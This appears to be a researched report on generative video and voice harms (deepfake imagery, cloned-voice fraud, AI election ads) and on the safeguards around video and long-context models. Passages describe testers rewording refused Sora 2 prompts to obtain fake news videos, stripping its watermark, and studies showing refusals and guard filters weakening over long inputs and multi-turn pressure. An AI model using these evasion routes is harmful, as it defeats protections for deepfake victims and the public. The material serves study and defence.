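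Under-18s in the UK can ask for sexual images of themselves to be removed through Report Remove, a service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed that at least some images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. By the end of June, analysts had confirmed illegal material in 268 such reports, compared with 221 in all of 2025. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. Part of the rise could also come from more children ticking the "faked" option, which has been available only since 2025.

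### Fraud with cloned faces and voices

A fraudster can clone a voice from a short recording, such as a clip on social media, and then phone the speaker's relative with a story about an accident or an arrest. Fraudsters also use cloned voices against companies, imitating an executive who wants an urgent payment. They can fake faces on video too. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the colleagues were deepfakes.

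In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Investment fraud made up 71% of those losses.

| Type of fraud | How criminals use AI | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share of all losses to that fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Fake videos and voices of celebrities or executives; mass-produced chat | $632 million | 7.3% |
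| Business email | Emails in an executive's style; cloned voices asking for payments | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and "distress" calls | Fake profiles and scripts; cloned voices of relatives | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | Altered voices and faces in online job interviews | $13 million | 3.5% |

Victims attributed a little over $5 million in losses to distress calls, the scam most people associate with voice cloning. Complainants aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but bore 39% of the losses. They lost an average of about $112,000 each, four times the average for everyone else.

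None of these figures separates video and voice from other uses of AI. The IC3 adds the label "AI related" to crimes of other types, and the label also covers text, including chatbots that keep thousands of conversations going at once. It also depends on what the victim noticed. The FBI argues that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, because total losses to investment fraud exceeded $8 billion. That may well be true, but the gap between AI-related losses and the total does not prove it, since investment fraud existed long before AI and many fraudsters presumably still work without it. The losses reported are serious, but the bureau gives no comparable totals for 2023 or 2024, so its figures do not establish a trend.

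### Whether people can recognise a fake

Experiments suggest that people are poor at detecting cloned voices by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial tool. When participants heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time. When they heard one clip and had to say whether it was real, they recognised the AI voices as AI about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

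In *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) played listeners 80 voices, half of them human. Listeners judged only 62% of the real voices to be human, compared with 58% of the clones and 41% of the AI voices that didn't imitate a specific person. People who listen for fakes evidently also reject many genuine recordings.

Video results are similar, though the clearest come from Runway, which develops a video generator. For *The Turing Reel* (2026), Runway showed 1,043 people 20 short clips each, some real and some generated by its Gen-4.5 model. People correctly told real clips from generated ones 57% of the time, and fewer than one in ten scored well enough to rule out luck. Runway has an interest in showing that its clips look realistic, and it chose the clips for the test. Short clips also give people fewer chances to spot a mistake than a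 long conversation does.

Participants in all three experiments knew that some of the material was fake. A father who hears his daughter crying on the phone has no such warning, so he may be worse at detecting a fake. But he can hang up and call her back, which no participant could do.

Labels only partly counter the influence of deepfakes. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence, then answered questions about the person's guilt. Some first read a warning that the video was fake. Even after a specific warning, most relied on the confession, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that the framing of the task encouraged this by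 making participants think they were supposed to answer from the video. Still, a law that requires only a label may leave much of a deepfake's influence in place.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns took up generative video quickly in 2026. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the ads. The figures imply that groups spent only about $60,000 in 2024, which is the main reason the multiple is so large.

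The growth over the year is more informative. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, began counting AI ads in the spring. It published its first figures in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and its September update in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported the October tally.

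| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million |

In May the AI ads accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that had been spent on advertising in congressional and governors' races. The project calls its figures an undercount. Its staff followed news stories about AI ads, searched for ads that carried an AI disclaimer and watched for deepfakes. By September they were also looking for other AI visuals, so some of the growth may come from the wider search.

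More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose that they contained AI, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true proportion could be higher, because a search for disclaimers favours ads that have them. Many of the undisclosed ads were probably legal. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that there was essentially no federal rule and that 28 states had passed laws on AI in political ads, most of them about disclosure. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of laws for the missing labels.

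AI ads are not always deceptive. Rogelberg describes uses that range from replacements for stock footage to an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. The $187 million total includes both harmless and deceptive uses, so it measures how widely campaigns adopted the technology but is a poor measure of how much they lied with it.

It also doesn't show whether the ads changed votes. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' electoral and social impact was yet to be seen. Strategists told The Express Tribune that AI videos can be persuasive, but strategists have an interest in saying so because they sell persuasion. To measure an effect, researchers would have to show an AI ad to randomly chosen voters and compare them with others who had not seen it.

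Experiments of that kind on ordinary political ads give some idea of what to expect. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 ads on about 34,000 people. The average ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale and had no clear effect on how people meant to vote. AI makes ads cheaper, but that does not make each one more persuasive. A convincing fake confession might still work differently from a normal attack ad. Clark and Lewandowsky's finding that warnings fail to cancel the effect of such a video is a reason not to dismiss that possibility.

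Much of the concern is about future harm. One expert told PolitiFact that voters would have "a harder and harder time telling truth from fiction", and that candidates would spend more time answering false stories. Both forecasts are plausible, and the detection experiments support the first. But the children in the UNICEF survey and the complainants in the FBI's figures have already been harmed.

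### Real footage dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. These people don't need to use a model themselves, as long as their audience knows what models can do. In September 2025, President Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI, although his staff had already indicated to reporters that it was genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

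Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, these denials won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had seen video of it.

That result is reassuring but may not last. The researchers collected their data before generators could produce convincing video with sound, when viewers had better reason to trust what they saw. In Lavan and colleagues' study, listeners took more than a third of real voices for AI, which suggests that trust has weakened at least for sound. Documented cases such as the White House video show that politicians use the tactic. No one yet knows how often it succeeds, and cases are hard to count because each one requires proof that the disputed recording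 is real.

### What the models are good for

Developers set cheaper film-making, education and accessibility against these harms. The evidence for them is thinner than the advertising, but it exists.

In the best-known example, from film, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said in July 2025 that the makers of the Argentine series *El Eternauta* had used generative AI for a shot of a collapsing building, and had finished it ten times faster than they could have with ordinary visual effects. He said the show could not otherwise have afforded the shot. This is a company's account of one sequence, and it doesn't cover what happens to effects artists if studios need only a tenth of their time. Low cost also helps political candidates with little money, who can now make ads that once required a crew.

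In *Generative AI for Learning*, Leiker and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 83 adults to a short lesson with either a conventional or a synthetic video. Both groups learned, with no significant difference between them. The experiment was small enough that it could have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that a school or employer can save the cost of filming without greatly reducing what people learn.

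Accessibility is the most persuasive case for voice cloning. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man whose motor neurone disease had made his speech very hard to understand. The researchers implanted electrodes in his brain, and their system decoded the words he was trying to say with up to 97.5% accuracy and spoke them in a synthetic version of his voice from before the illness. Criminals can also copy a person's voice from old recordings to make a fake distress call convincing, but a developer that removed this ability altogether would take it from patients too.

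## How do safeguards in a video model work, and how well?

Developers usually leave an ability such as voice cloning in a model and try to stop people from misusing it. They filter the training data, check requests and finished clips, ask for consent before anyone uses a real face, and mark what the model produces. In OpenAI's own tests, the filters on its video generator Sora 2 blocked more than 95% of harmful clips in every category the company reported. Outside testers still got Sora 2 to produce fake footage for most of the false news stories they tried.

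### One request, from training data to account ban

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the checks that would apply if a user uploaded a photograph of a colleague and asked for a video of her undressing. OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 and closed the product on 26 April 2026.

The earliest safeguard is the choice of training data. OpenAI filtered its data and used classifiers to help keep out harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors. Google DeepMind filtered Gemini Omni Flash's training videos for safety, legal compliance and quality. A model trained on little explicit material should be worse at producing it. But filtering cannot remove the ability to animate a stranger's face, because a model learns that from ordinary footage. Neither company published how much material it removed.

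Next, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded image, and if either breaks the rules, Sora 2 refuses before generating anything. At launch OpenAI also restricted all video uploads and any image showing a photorealistic person, so Sora 2 would have rejected the colleague's photograph. This blanket rule is hard to get around, but it also stops users from animating a picture of their own grandmother.

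If the request passes, the model makes the clip and a second set of filters checks it. They scan video frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. One classifier looks for child sexual abuse material. A separate model, which OpenAI trained to apply its content policies, can block anything the first check missed. Checking the clip matters because a harmless prompt can produce a harmful video. Sound is harder to check because a transcript records the words but doesn't show whose voice it was. OpenAI concedes in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that perfect protection for audio is difficult.

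A clip that passes the earlier checks carries marks showing that AI made it. OpenAI also scanned everything in the app's public feed, with stricter limits than for private clips. Users could report videos, profiles, comments and messages, and staff reviewed the most serious cases. OpenAI could remove a video or penalise the account, and gave the user a chance to respond. This comes late for the colleague, because a ban does not delete a clip that its maker has already saved or sent to the rest of the office.

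OpenAI applied the filters more strictly to users it believed were under 18 and to any upload that seemed to show a minor. All these checks run on the developer's servers, so someone running an open-weight generator on their own computer can leave them out.

### Consent to use a face or a voice

A filter may recognise a face, but it cannot tell whether the person agreed to appear. Sora 2 dealt with this through a feature called cameos, which OpenAI later renamed characters:

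1. A person records their face and voice in the app, which counts as opting in.
2. They choose which other users may put them in a video.
3. When someone does so, OpenAI applies extra filters. The person can also turn on a stricter setting, which limits major changes to their appearance and keeps them out of embarrassing situations.
4. They can see every video that features them, including other users' drafts, and can delete or report it.
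5. They can withdraw permission at any time.

The fourth step is unusual and valuable because victims of deepfakes often do not know that a video exists. Withdrawing permission helps less because it only stops new videos.

By March 2026, OpenAI also let users make videos from photographs of family and friends, provided the uploader declared that everyone in the picture had consented. This is much weaker protection than a cameo because the declaration comes from the person who wants the video, so the user with the colleague's photograph could get past it by lying. To compensate, OpenAI applied stricter filters than it did for characters and always put a watermark on these videos when users shared them. In practice, the company had stopped blocking such images and now relied on its filters to catch misuse.

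Google checks a user's identity before creating an avatar, a digital double that looks and sounds like them. According to eWeek, users must record themselves speaking a series of numbers, probably because someone who only has an old clip of another person won't have footage of them reading the right numbers. This makes impersonation harder, but how much harder depends on how well Google can tell a live recording from a synthetic one, and the company has published no error rate for the check. The check also applies only to avatars. Omni can edit uploaded footage too, and the people in that footage may never have recorded anything for Google.

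### Hidden watermarks and signed file data

Developers mark AI-made clips in two main ways. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, hides a signal in the picture or sound. C2PA, an open standard from an industry coalition, attaches a signed record to the file. Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts* lists both for videos made with Omni in the Gemini app, Flow or YouTube.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how the hidden mark works. After a model finishes an image, a neural network called an encoder makes changes to it that viewers should not notice. A matching network, the decoder, later looks for the mark without the original image or the prompt. The mark also carries a short code, which can, for example, tell different models apart. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any generator.

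A stronger watermark survives more editing but is easier to see, and one that carries a longer code is harder to hide. Designers have to balance these effects and decide how much evidence counts as a match. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking systems at a setting where each would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. A platform that checked a billion unmarked images at that setting would wrongly label a million of them as AI-made. A large platform would therefore want a stricter setting, which would miss more real watermarks.

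A C2PA record, called a manifest, lists where a file came from, how people edited it and whether they used AI. The software or camera that makes the file signs the manifest cryptographically, so a checker can verify who signed it and whether the file has changed since. A manifest gives much more information than a watermark. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that a manifest describes a file's history and does not prove that the content is true. For example, a camera can sign genuine footage of a staged event.

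The manifest is also easy to lose. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip it out, often unintentionally, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, but video compression can damage it. Almost every video passes through a codec, software that shrinks the file by discarding detail viewers are unlikely to miss, and an invisible watermark consists of that kind of detail. *Pixel Seal* (2025) reports that two common codecs, H.264 and HEVC, made the hidden code harder to recover for every method it tested. *COVER* (2026) argues that video watermarks should be designed mainly to survive compression, which earlier ones treated as one kind of damage among many.

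| | SynthID | C2PA |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information is | In the picture or sound | In signed data attached to the file |
| What it can show | That a participating company's tool made the content, plus a short code | Who signed the file, which tools they used and what they edited |
| After re-encoding | Weaker, but often still readable | Usually lost |
| After a screenshot | Often still readable | Lost |
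| If a checker finds nothing | No conclusion | No conclusion |

Watermarks and C2PA records work better together. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests that a watermark can contain a pointer to the full C2PA record, so that a checker can recover the record after a platform has stripped it. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside C2PA, and it extended the watermark to audio in July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public checking tool, which gives no verdict when it finds no mark. That caution is right, since an unmarked clip may be real, may have lost its mark or may come from a generator that never added one.

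Google's use of SynthID has grown quickly. Gowal and colleagues counted over ten billion marked images and video frames in 2025, and *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) gives a figure of more than 100 billion images and videos. Wider use gives more people reason to attack the system. The broadcasters' association EBU notes that internet users have built tools they say can remove SynthID. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. That should keep the mark on most casual users' clips, but a determined fraudster may still remove it.

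### What platforms do with the marks

A hidden mark helps an ordinary viewer only if a platform or a checking tool reads it. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether platforms do this. On 21 September 2026, they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen carried machine-readable marks. After 24 hours, they recorded which posts the platforms had labelled as AI.

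| Platform | Posts labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

Gemini was the only tool whose output all four platforms labelled every time. OpenAI's files carried both C2PA data and SynthID, yet TikTok and YouTube labelled none of them. The researchers used one new account and a small set of files, so the ranking of the platforms could easily change. But the results show that platforms can fail to act on marks even when nobody has tampered with them.

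Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts where they could. The platforms had stripped most of the original marks, but Google's and OpenAI's own tools could still detect theirs. This is encouraging evidence that SynthID survives ordinary uploading, which matters when a clip moves between platforms, because the second platform may have no other way to tell that it is AI-generated. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently attached its own AI label to the downloaded file.

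Labelling seems to be improving. In an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, Instagram labelled only 14% of AI uploads. That test covered fewer tools, so some of the difference may come from the choice of files. Results are worse for clips that people post outside tests. In a sample of posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with search terms such as "war" and "flood", experts identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. Some people who posted the other 29 may have removed the marks or used tools that add none. The experts counted only clips with clear signs of AI, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

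### OpenAI's test results for Sora 2

OpenAI tested its filters with thousands of prompts its testers had written to provoke harmful output. It ran the prompts through a version of Sora 2 that does not refuse requests, then measured how well the filters sorted the resulting videos. One reported measure, "not_unsafe", is the share of harmful videos the filters blocked, and the other, "not_overrefuse", is the share of acceptable videos they let through. The last two columns of the table convert these shares into errors.

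| Category | Harmful videos blocked | Acceptable videos allowed | Harmful videos missed, per 1,000 | Acceptable videos blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 40 | 38 |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 16 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 3 | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 49 | 30 |
| Political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 45 | 13 |
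| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 32 | 9 |

The self-harm filter missed the fewest harmful videos and wrongly blocked the most acceptable ones, which suggests that OpenAI deliberately made it strict. The political persuasion filter was more lenient. For sexual content, both error rates were lower when the video used a real person's likeness. This category is the closest to intimate deepfakes, and 98.4% is a good result for a single layer of safeguards.

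The figures cover only the check on finished videos. In the product, the prompt filter would already have stopped some of these requests, so fewer harmful videos should have reached users than the table implies. However, OpenAI tested a fixed set of prompts, and real users can learn from each refusal. Because the test began with prompts meant to cause trouble, the acceptable videos were probably harder to judge than typical ones, and the false alarm rate for everyday requests was probably lower. OpenAI gave no results for fraud, impersonation or invented news, although its rules prohibited misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud.

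Google has published less. It released the model card for Gemini Omni Flash at launch in May 2026 without capability results, which it promised to add when it opened the model to developers. Those results were to cover how well the model generates and edits video, so they would not have shown how often its filters fail. Google named the kinds of safety testing it had done, including attacks by specialist teams from outside the group that built the model, but gave no figures.

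Developers got access on 30 June. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the latest update of the Omni Flash card to 27 August, and the card for Omni 1.2 Flash to 5 November. A guide on the developer website Agentpedia, written after the August update, still listed the lack of public benchmarks as a limitation of the model. The guide is second-hand evidence and predates the November card, so Google may have supplied the results, but they were not available when millions of subscribers began using the model.

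### Choosing how strict to be

A filter with a high catch rate can still block far more legitimate requests than abusive ones if abuse is rare. Suppose a hypothetical video service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 seek an intimate deepfake. Its filter blocks 97% of these, so it stops 970 and misses 30. It also wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,000 requests, or 9,990. Only about one in eleven of the 10,960 blocked requests was an attempt at abuse.

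Suppose the company makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of the deepfakes but wrongly blocks 3% of everything else. Twenty fewer deepfakes get through each day, and the service turns away 19,980 more legitimate requests. The change is worthwhile if one intimate deepfake does more harm than 999 mistaken refusals. Many people would say it does, since a refusal annoys a user for a minute and a deepfake can follow its victim for years. But with each further step, the number of mistaken refusals for every deepfake stopped would rise, and the filter would eventually block almost everyone.

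The company can block fewer legitimate requests by applying the filter more selectively. Suppose 50,000 of the daily requests include a picture of a real person, and all 1,000 attempts at abuse are among them. If the company runs the original filter only on those requests, it still misses 30 deepfakes but blocks just 490 legitimate requests. This is a good argument for treating uploads of real people more strictly than other requests, as OpenAI did. A company can also send blocked requests to a slower, more careful check.

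| Setting | Deepfakes that get through | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 97%, with 1% false alarms | 30 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Catches 99%, with 3% false alarms | 10 | 29,970 | 3% |
| First setting, only on pictures of real people | 30 | 490 | 66% |
| First setting, plus a second check that clears 90% of false alarms and 1% of true ones | 40 | 999 | 49% |

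Because so few blocks are correct, if the service in the first row banned everyone after one blocked request, it would ban about ten innocent users for each guilty one. Waiting for several blocked requests helps, but false alarms don't occur at random. A nurse making training videos may set off the same filter every time, whereas random false alarms would give an innocent user only a one-in-a-million chance of three in a row. So a company still needs people to review bans and a way for users to appeal.

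But it cannot wait too long, because a user who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, a user who tried ten times would have a 26% chance of getting at least one deepfake, and after 23 attempts the chance would pass one half. A user who also learned from the refusals would do better. The catch rate per request, the kind of figure OpenAI published, is therefore a poor measure of how often a determined person succeeds. Limiting repeated attempts may protect victims more than raising the catch rate by another percentage point.

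### What outside testers found

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, tested Sora 2 two weeks after its launch. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, report that two analysts asked the model for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online. They left out claims about named public officials, whom Sora 2 was supposed to refuse to depict. If the model refused a request, they reworded the request up to twice. Sora 2 produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, including all five that had come from Russian influence operations. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts.

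Sora 2 produced videos for 11 of the claims at the first attempt. It initially refused the other nine, but produced videos for five of them after rewording. This supports the point about persistence, though the numbers are small. If the 20 claims were a random sample, the true success rate could be from about 58% to 92%, which is high even at the low end.

This 80% does not show that OpenAI's 95.5% for political persuasion was false. OpenAI measured how reliably its filters enforced the categories it had chosen, while NewsGuard tested a kind of harm that no category in OpenAI's results clearly covers. Many of NewsGuard's clips were not political persuasion. One showed a supposed Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company would not sponsor the Super Bowl. A filter would also struggle to catch false claims like these, because a fake news report looks much like a comedy sketch or a scene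 from a drama, and only someone who knows the facts can tell that the claim is false.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that the company acts when it detects misuse, and pointed to its watermarks, C2PA data and internal search tools, which can trace a clip back to Sora. Felix did not answer a question about how easily people could remove the visible watermark. The analysts had removed it in about four minutes, leaving only some blurring.

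Other testers reported failures in areas that OpenAI's figures do cover. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) recounts that misinformation researchers told the *Guardian* they had generated scenes of mass shootings and bomb scares, and called the safeguards "not real". Their finding shows that people who set out to make violent videos could do so, but they gave no success rate, so it is compatible with a filter that blocks 95% of such videos.

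Some gaps in safeguards close quickly. On 10 October 2025, NewsGuard's analysts got around the ban on public figures and obtained videos resembling President Zelensky of Ukraine. The same request failed when they repeated it from several accounts five and six days later, so OpenAI may have fixed the fault. A published test of a video model can therefore go out of date within a week, as its safeguards get stronger or weaker.

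The marks did not always help viewers, even when intact. NewsGuard found three Sora videos that seemed to show police pepper-spraying protesters and together drew millions of views. The Sora watermark was still visible, but many users appeared to believe the footage was real.

Asking a chatbot whether a video is AI-made is an unreliable alternative. In a later NewsGuard test, reported by The Decoder, Grok failed to recognise 95% of Sora videos as AI-made, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. ChatGPT did poorly even though OpenAI made both it and Sora. Gemini can detect the SynthID watermark, but OpenAI did not begin using it until May 2026, after Sora had closed. Without a mark it can read, a chatbot has to judge a video by its appearance, so its answer that a video is real is very weak evidence.

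## What does a very long context window add to the decision?

A million-token context window lets a model work with about 2,500 pages at once. It also makes the model harder to test, because safeguards that hold on a short prompt can weaken over a long input or a long conversation. Labs have restricted access to long windows, but mainly because of speed and cost. No lab is publicly known to have delayed a model because its context window was too long to be safe.

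### What fits in a million tokens

OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, had a context window of about 2,000 tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives a limit of about 8.4 hours of audio or a million tokens. For video, the software developer Willison (2024) relayed Google's figure of one hour per million tokens. The table applies these rates to smaller windows.

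| Context window | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 10 pages | 2 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 128,000 tokens | 320 pages | 65 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 2,500 pages | 8.4 hours | 1 hour |

With a context window of a few thousand tokens, the user has to choose which part of the material to give the model. A programmer can paste in one file, but the model cannot detect that a change to it breaks another. A model with a million-token window can read all of a modest code base and trace a bug from one file to another. It could also read about 3,500 emails of 200 words each, which for many people is several years' worth.

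By late 2026, leading models normally had context windows of about a million tokens. The prices below are list prices for a single 900,000-token input and exclude output.

| Model | Context window | Price of a 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 tokens | $18.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million tokens | $7.20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 million tokens | $2.70 |

The figures come from OpenAI, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*. A context window usually has to hold the model's answer as well as the user's material. OpenAI caps input to Astra at 922,000 tokens, which leaves room for 128,000 tokens of output. Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens for input, reasoning and output together.

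### The staged release of Gemini 1.5 Pro

When Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, the largest context window of any publicly available language model was 200,000 tokens, according to Google's *Gemini 1.5* (2024). Google made 128,000 tokens the standard size, and that version began as a limited preview, according to 9to5Google. A limited group of developers and business customers could try up to a million tokens in a private preview. Google also reported promising research tests at 10 million tokens but did not offer that size to anyone.

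Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini Pro 1.5* reported Demis Hassabis as saying that more customers would get the long window after Google had collected feedback, made the model faster and reduced the computing power it needed. These reasons concern cost and quality. *Google Unveils Gemini 1.5 Pro LLM With Staggering 1M-Token Context Window* reported that the model took between 20 seconds and a minute to answer, and Google's *What is a long context window?* called the full window "computationally intensive".

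Long inputs take a lot of computation because, in the standard design, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the length. A million tokens is about 8 times as many as 128,000 but needs about 61 times as many comparisons. Developers have found ways to reduce this work, but a long prompt still takes much more computation than a short one.

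Since then, labs have largely replaced the waiting list with pricing. Anthropic offered a million-token context window as an opt-in test feature from August 2025 and later made it standard on Claude 4.6 and newer models, according to OpenGateway's *1M context*. OpenAI doubles its input price for Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Google lists no such surcharge for Neon.

The limits that remain also look like cost controls. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5 a million-token window on its API, where customers pay for each token, but subscribers who chat with the same model for a flat monthly fee get 500,000 tokens. If Anthropic thought the longer window was dangerous, it would have little reason to sell it to any developer with an API account.

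### Refusals over long inputs

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most tests of that training use short prompts. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a request comes with up to 200,000 tokens of other material. They gave four models harmful and harmless multi-step tasks that used simulated tools, such as a search engine. The added material was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks, placed before or after the request.

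Random padding affected models' refusal rates differently. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate changed little until the input neared the limit of its context window.

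A higher refusal rate did not necessarily mean a model had become safer. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so its extra refusals may have reflected a general loss of ability rather than greater caution. Grok 4 Fast, sold with a window of 2 million tokens, scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens. It refused fewer harmful requests but could no longer carry them out.

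Newer models lack that accidental protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Some runs filled the million-token window, and the rebuilt programs passed 87.6% of the hidden checks. The exact refusal rates of four models from 2025 are therefore out of date, but weaker refusals would matter more in a model that stays competent at that length.

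The filters around a model can also fail on long inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) tested models that developers use to detect unsafe content. As inputs grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe content the models caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. Their ability to recognise safe content barely changed, so the added errors were mainly unsafe content that they missed.

The main cause was dilution. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when harmless text filled the extra space, but only from 85% to 68% when the unsafe passage was repeated to fill it. A filter seems to respond to the proportion of a text that is harmful, and a paragraph is a tiny proportion of a book. The longest inputs in this test were about 30,000 tokens, or 3% of a million-token context window.

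A developer can cut the input into pieces and check each one, but this produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer divides a million tokens into 125 pieces and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces. If the errors are independent, a harmless input has a 72% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The filter would also miss harm that appears only across several pieces. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that attackers can also use long inputs to get around refusals.

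### Refusals over long conversations

A conversation can weaken a model's safeguards long before it fills the context window. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing models that had at first refused harmful requests. The share of safe replies began to fall around the third or fourth turn and was roughly 45% by the eleventh. If each turn took 500 tokens, all eleven would total 5,500 tokens.

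Later in the longest conversations, the simulated user's messages became less harmful, but the models' replies did not recover accordingly. This suggests that a model responds to the whole conversation, including its own earlier concessions, and not just to the latest message. The researchers caution that their results do not prove that accumulated context is the only cause. A long context window could prolong the problem by keeping the early part of the conversation available to the model.

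Anthropic publishes results for single prompts and for conversations. The figures below are for Fable 5.1 without its production filters and, in the API column, also without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation). The single-prompt column gives harmless replies, and the conversation columns give the share of conversations in which every reply was appropriate.

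| Subject | Single prompts, API | Conversations, API | Conversations, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |

Some of the gap comes from the scoring, since one bad reply fails a whole conversation. If every reply had an independent 99.3% chance of being appropriate, about 93% of ten-reply conversations would pass. The actual score of 60% is far lower, although its margin of error is 14 points either way. The conversations were also harder, because the simulated users followed expert-written scripts meant to steer the model towards harm. The two columns therefore don't measure the effect of length alone, but they do show that a nearly perfect score on single prompts is a poor guide to how a model handles a conversation.

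Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The instructions in the Claude app corrected much of this. A business that builds on the API has to write its own instructions, so the model's safety can depend heavily on which business deploys it.

### What OpenAI changed after August 2025

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, as it faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. "As the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade," OpenAI wrote. For example, it said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

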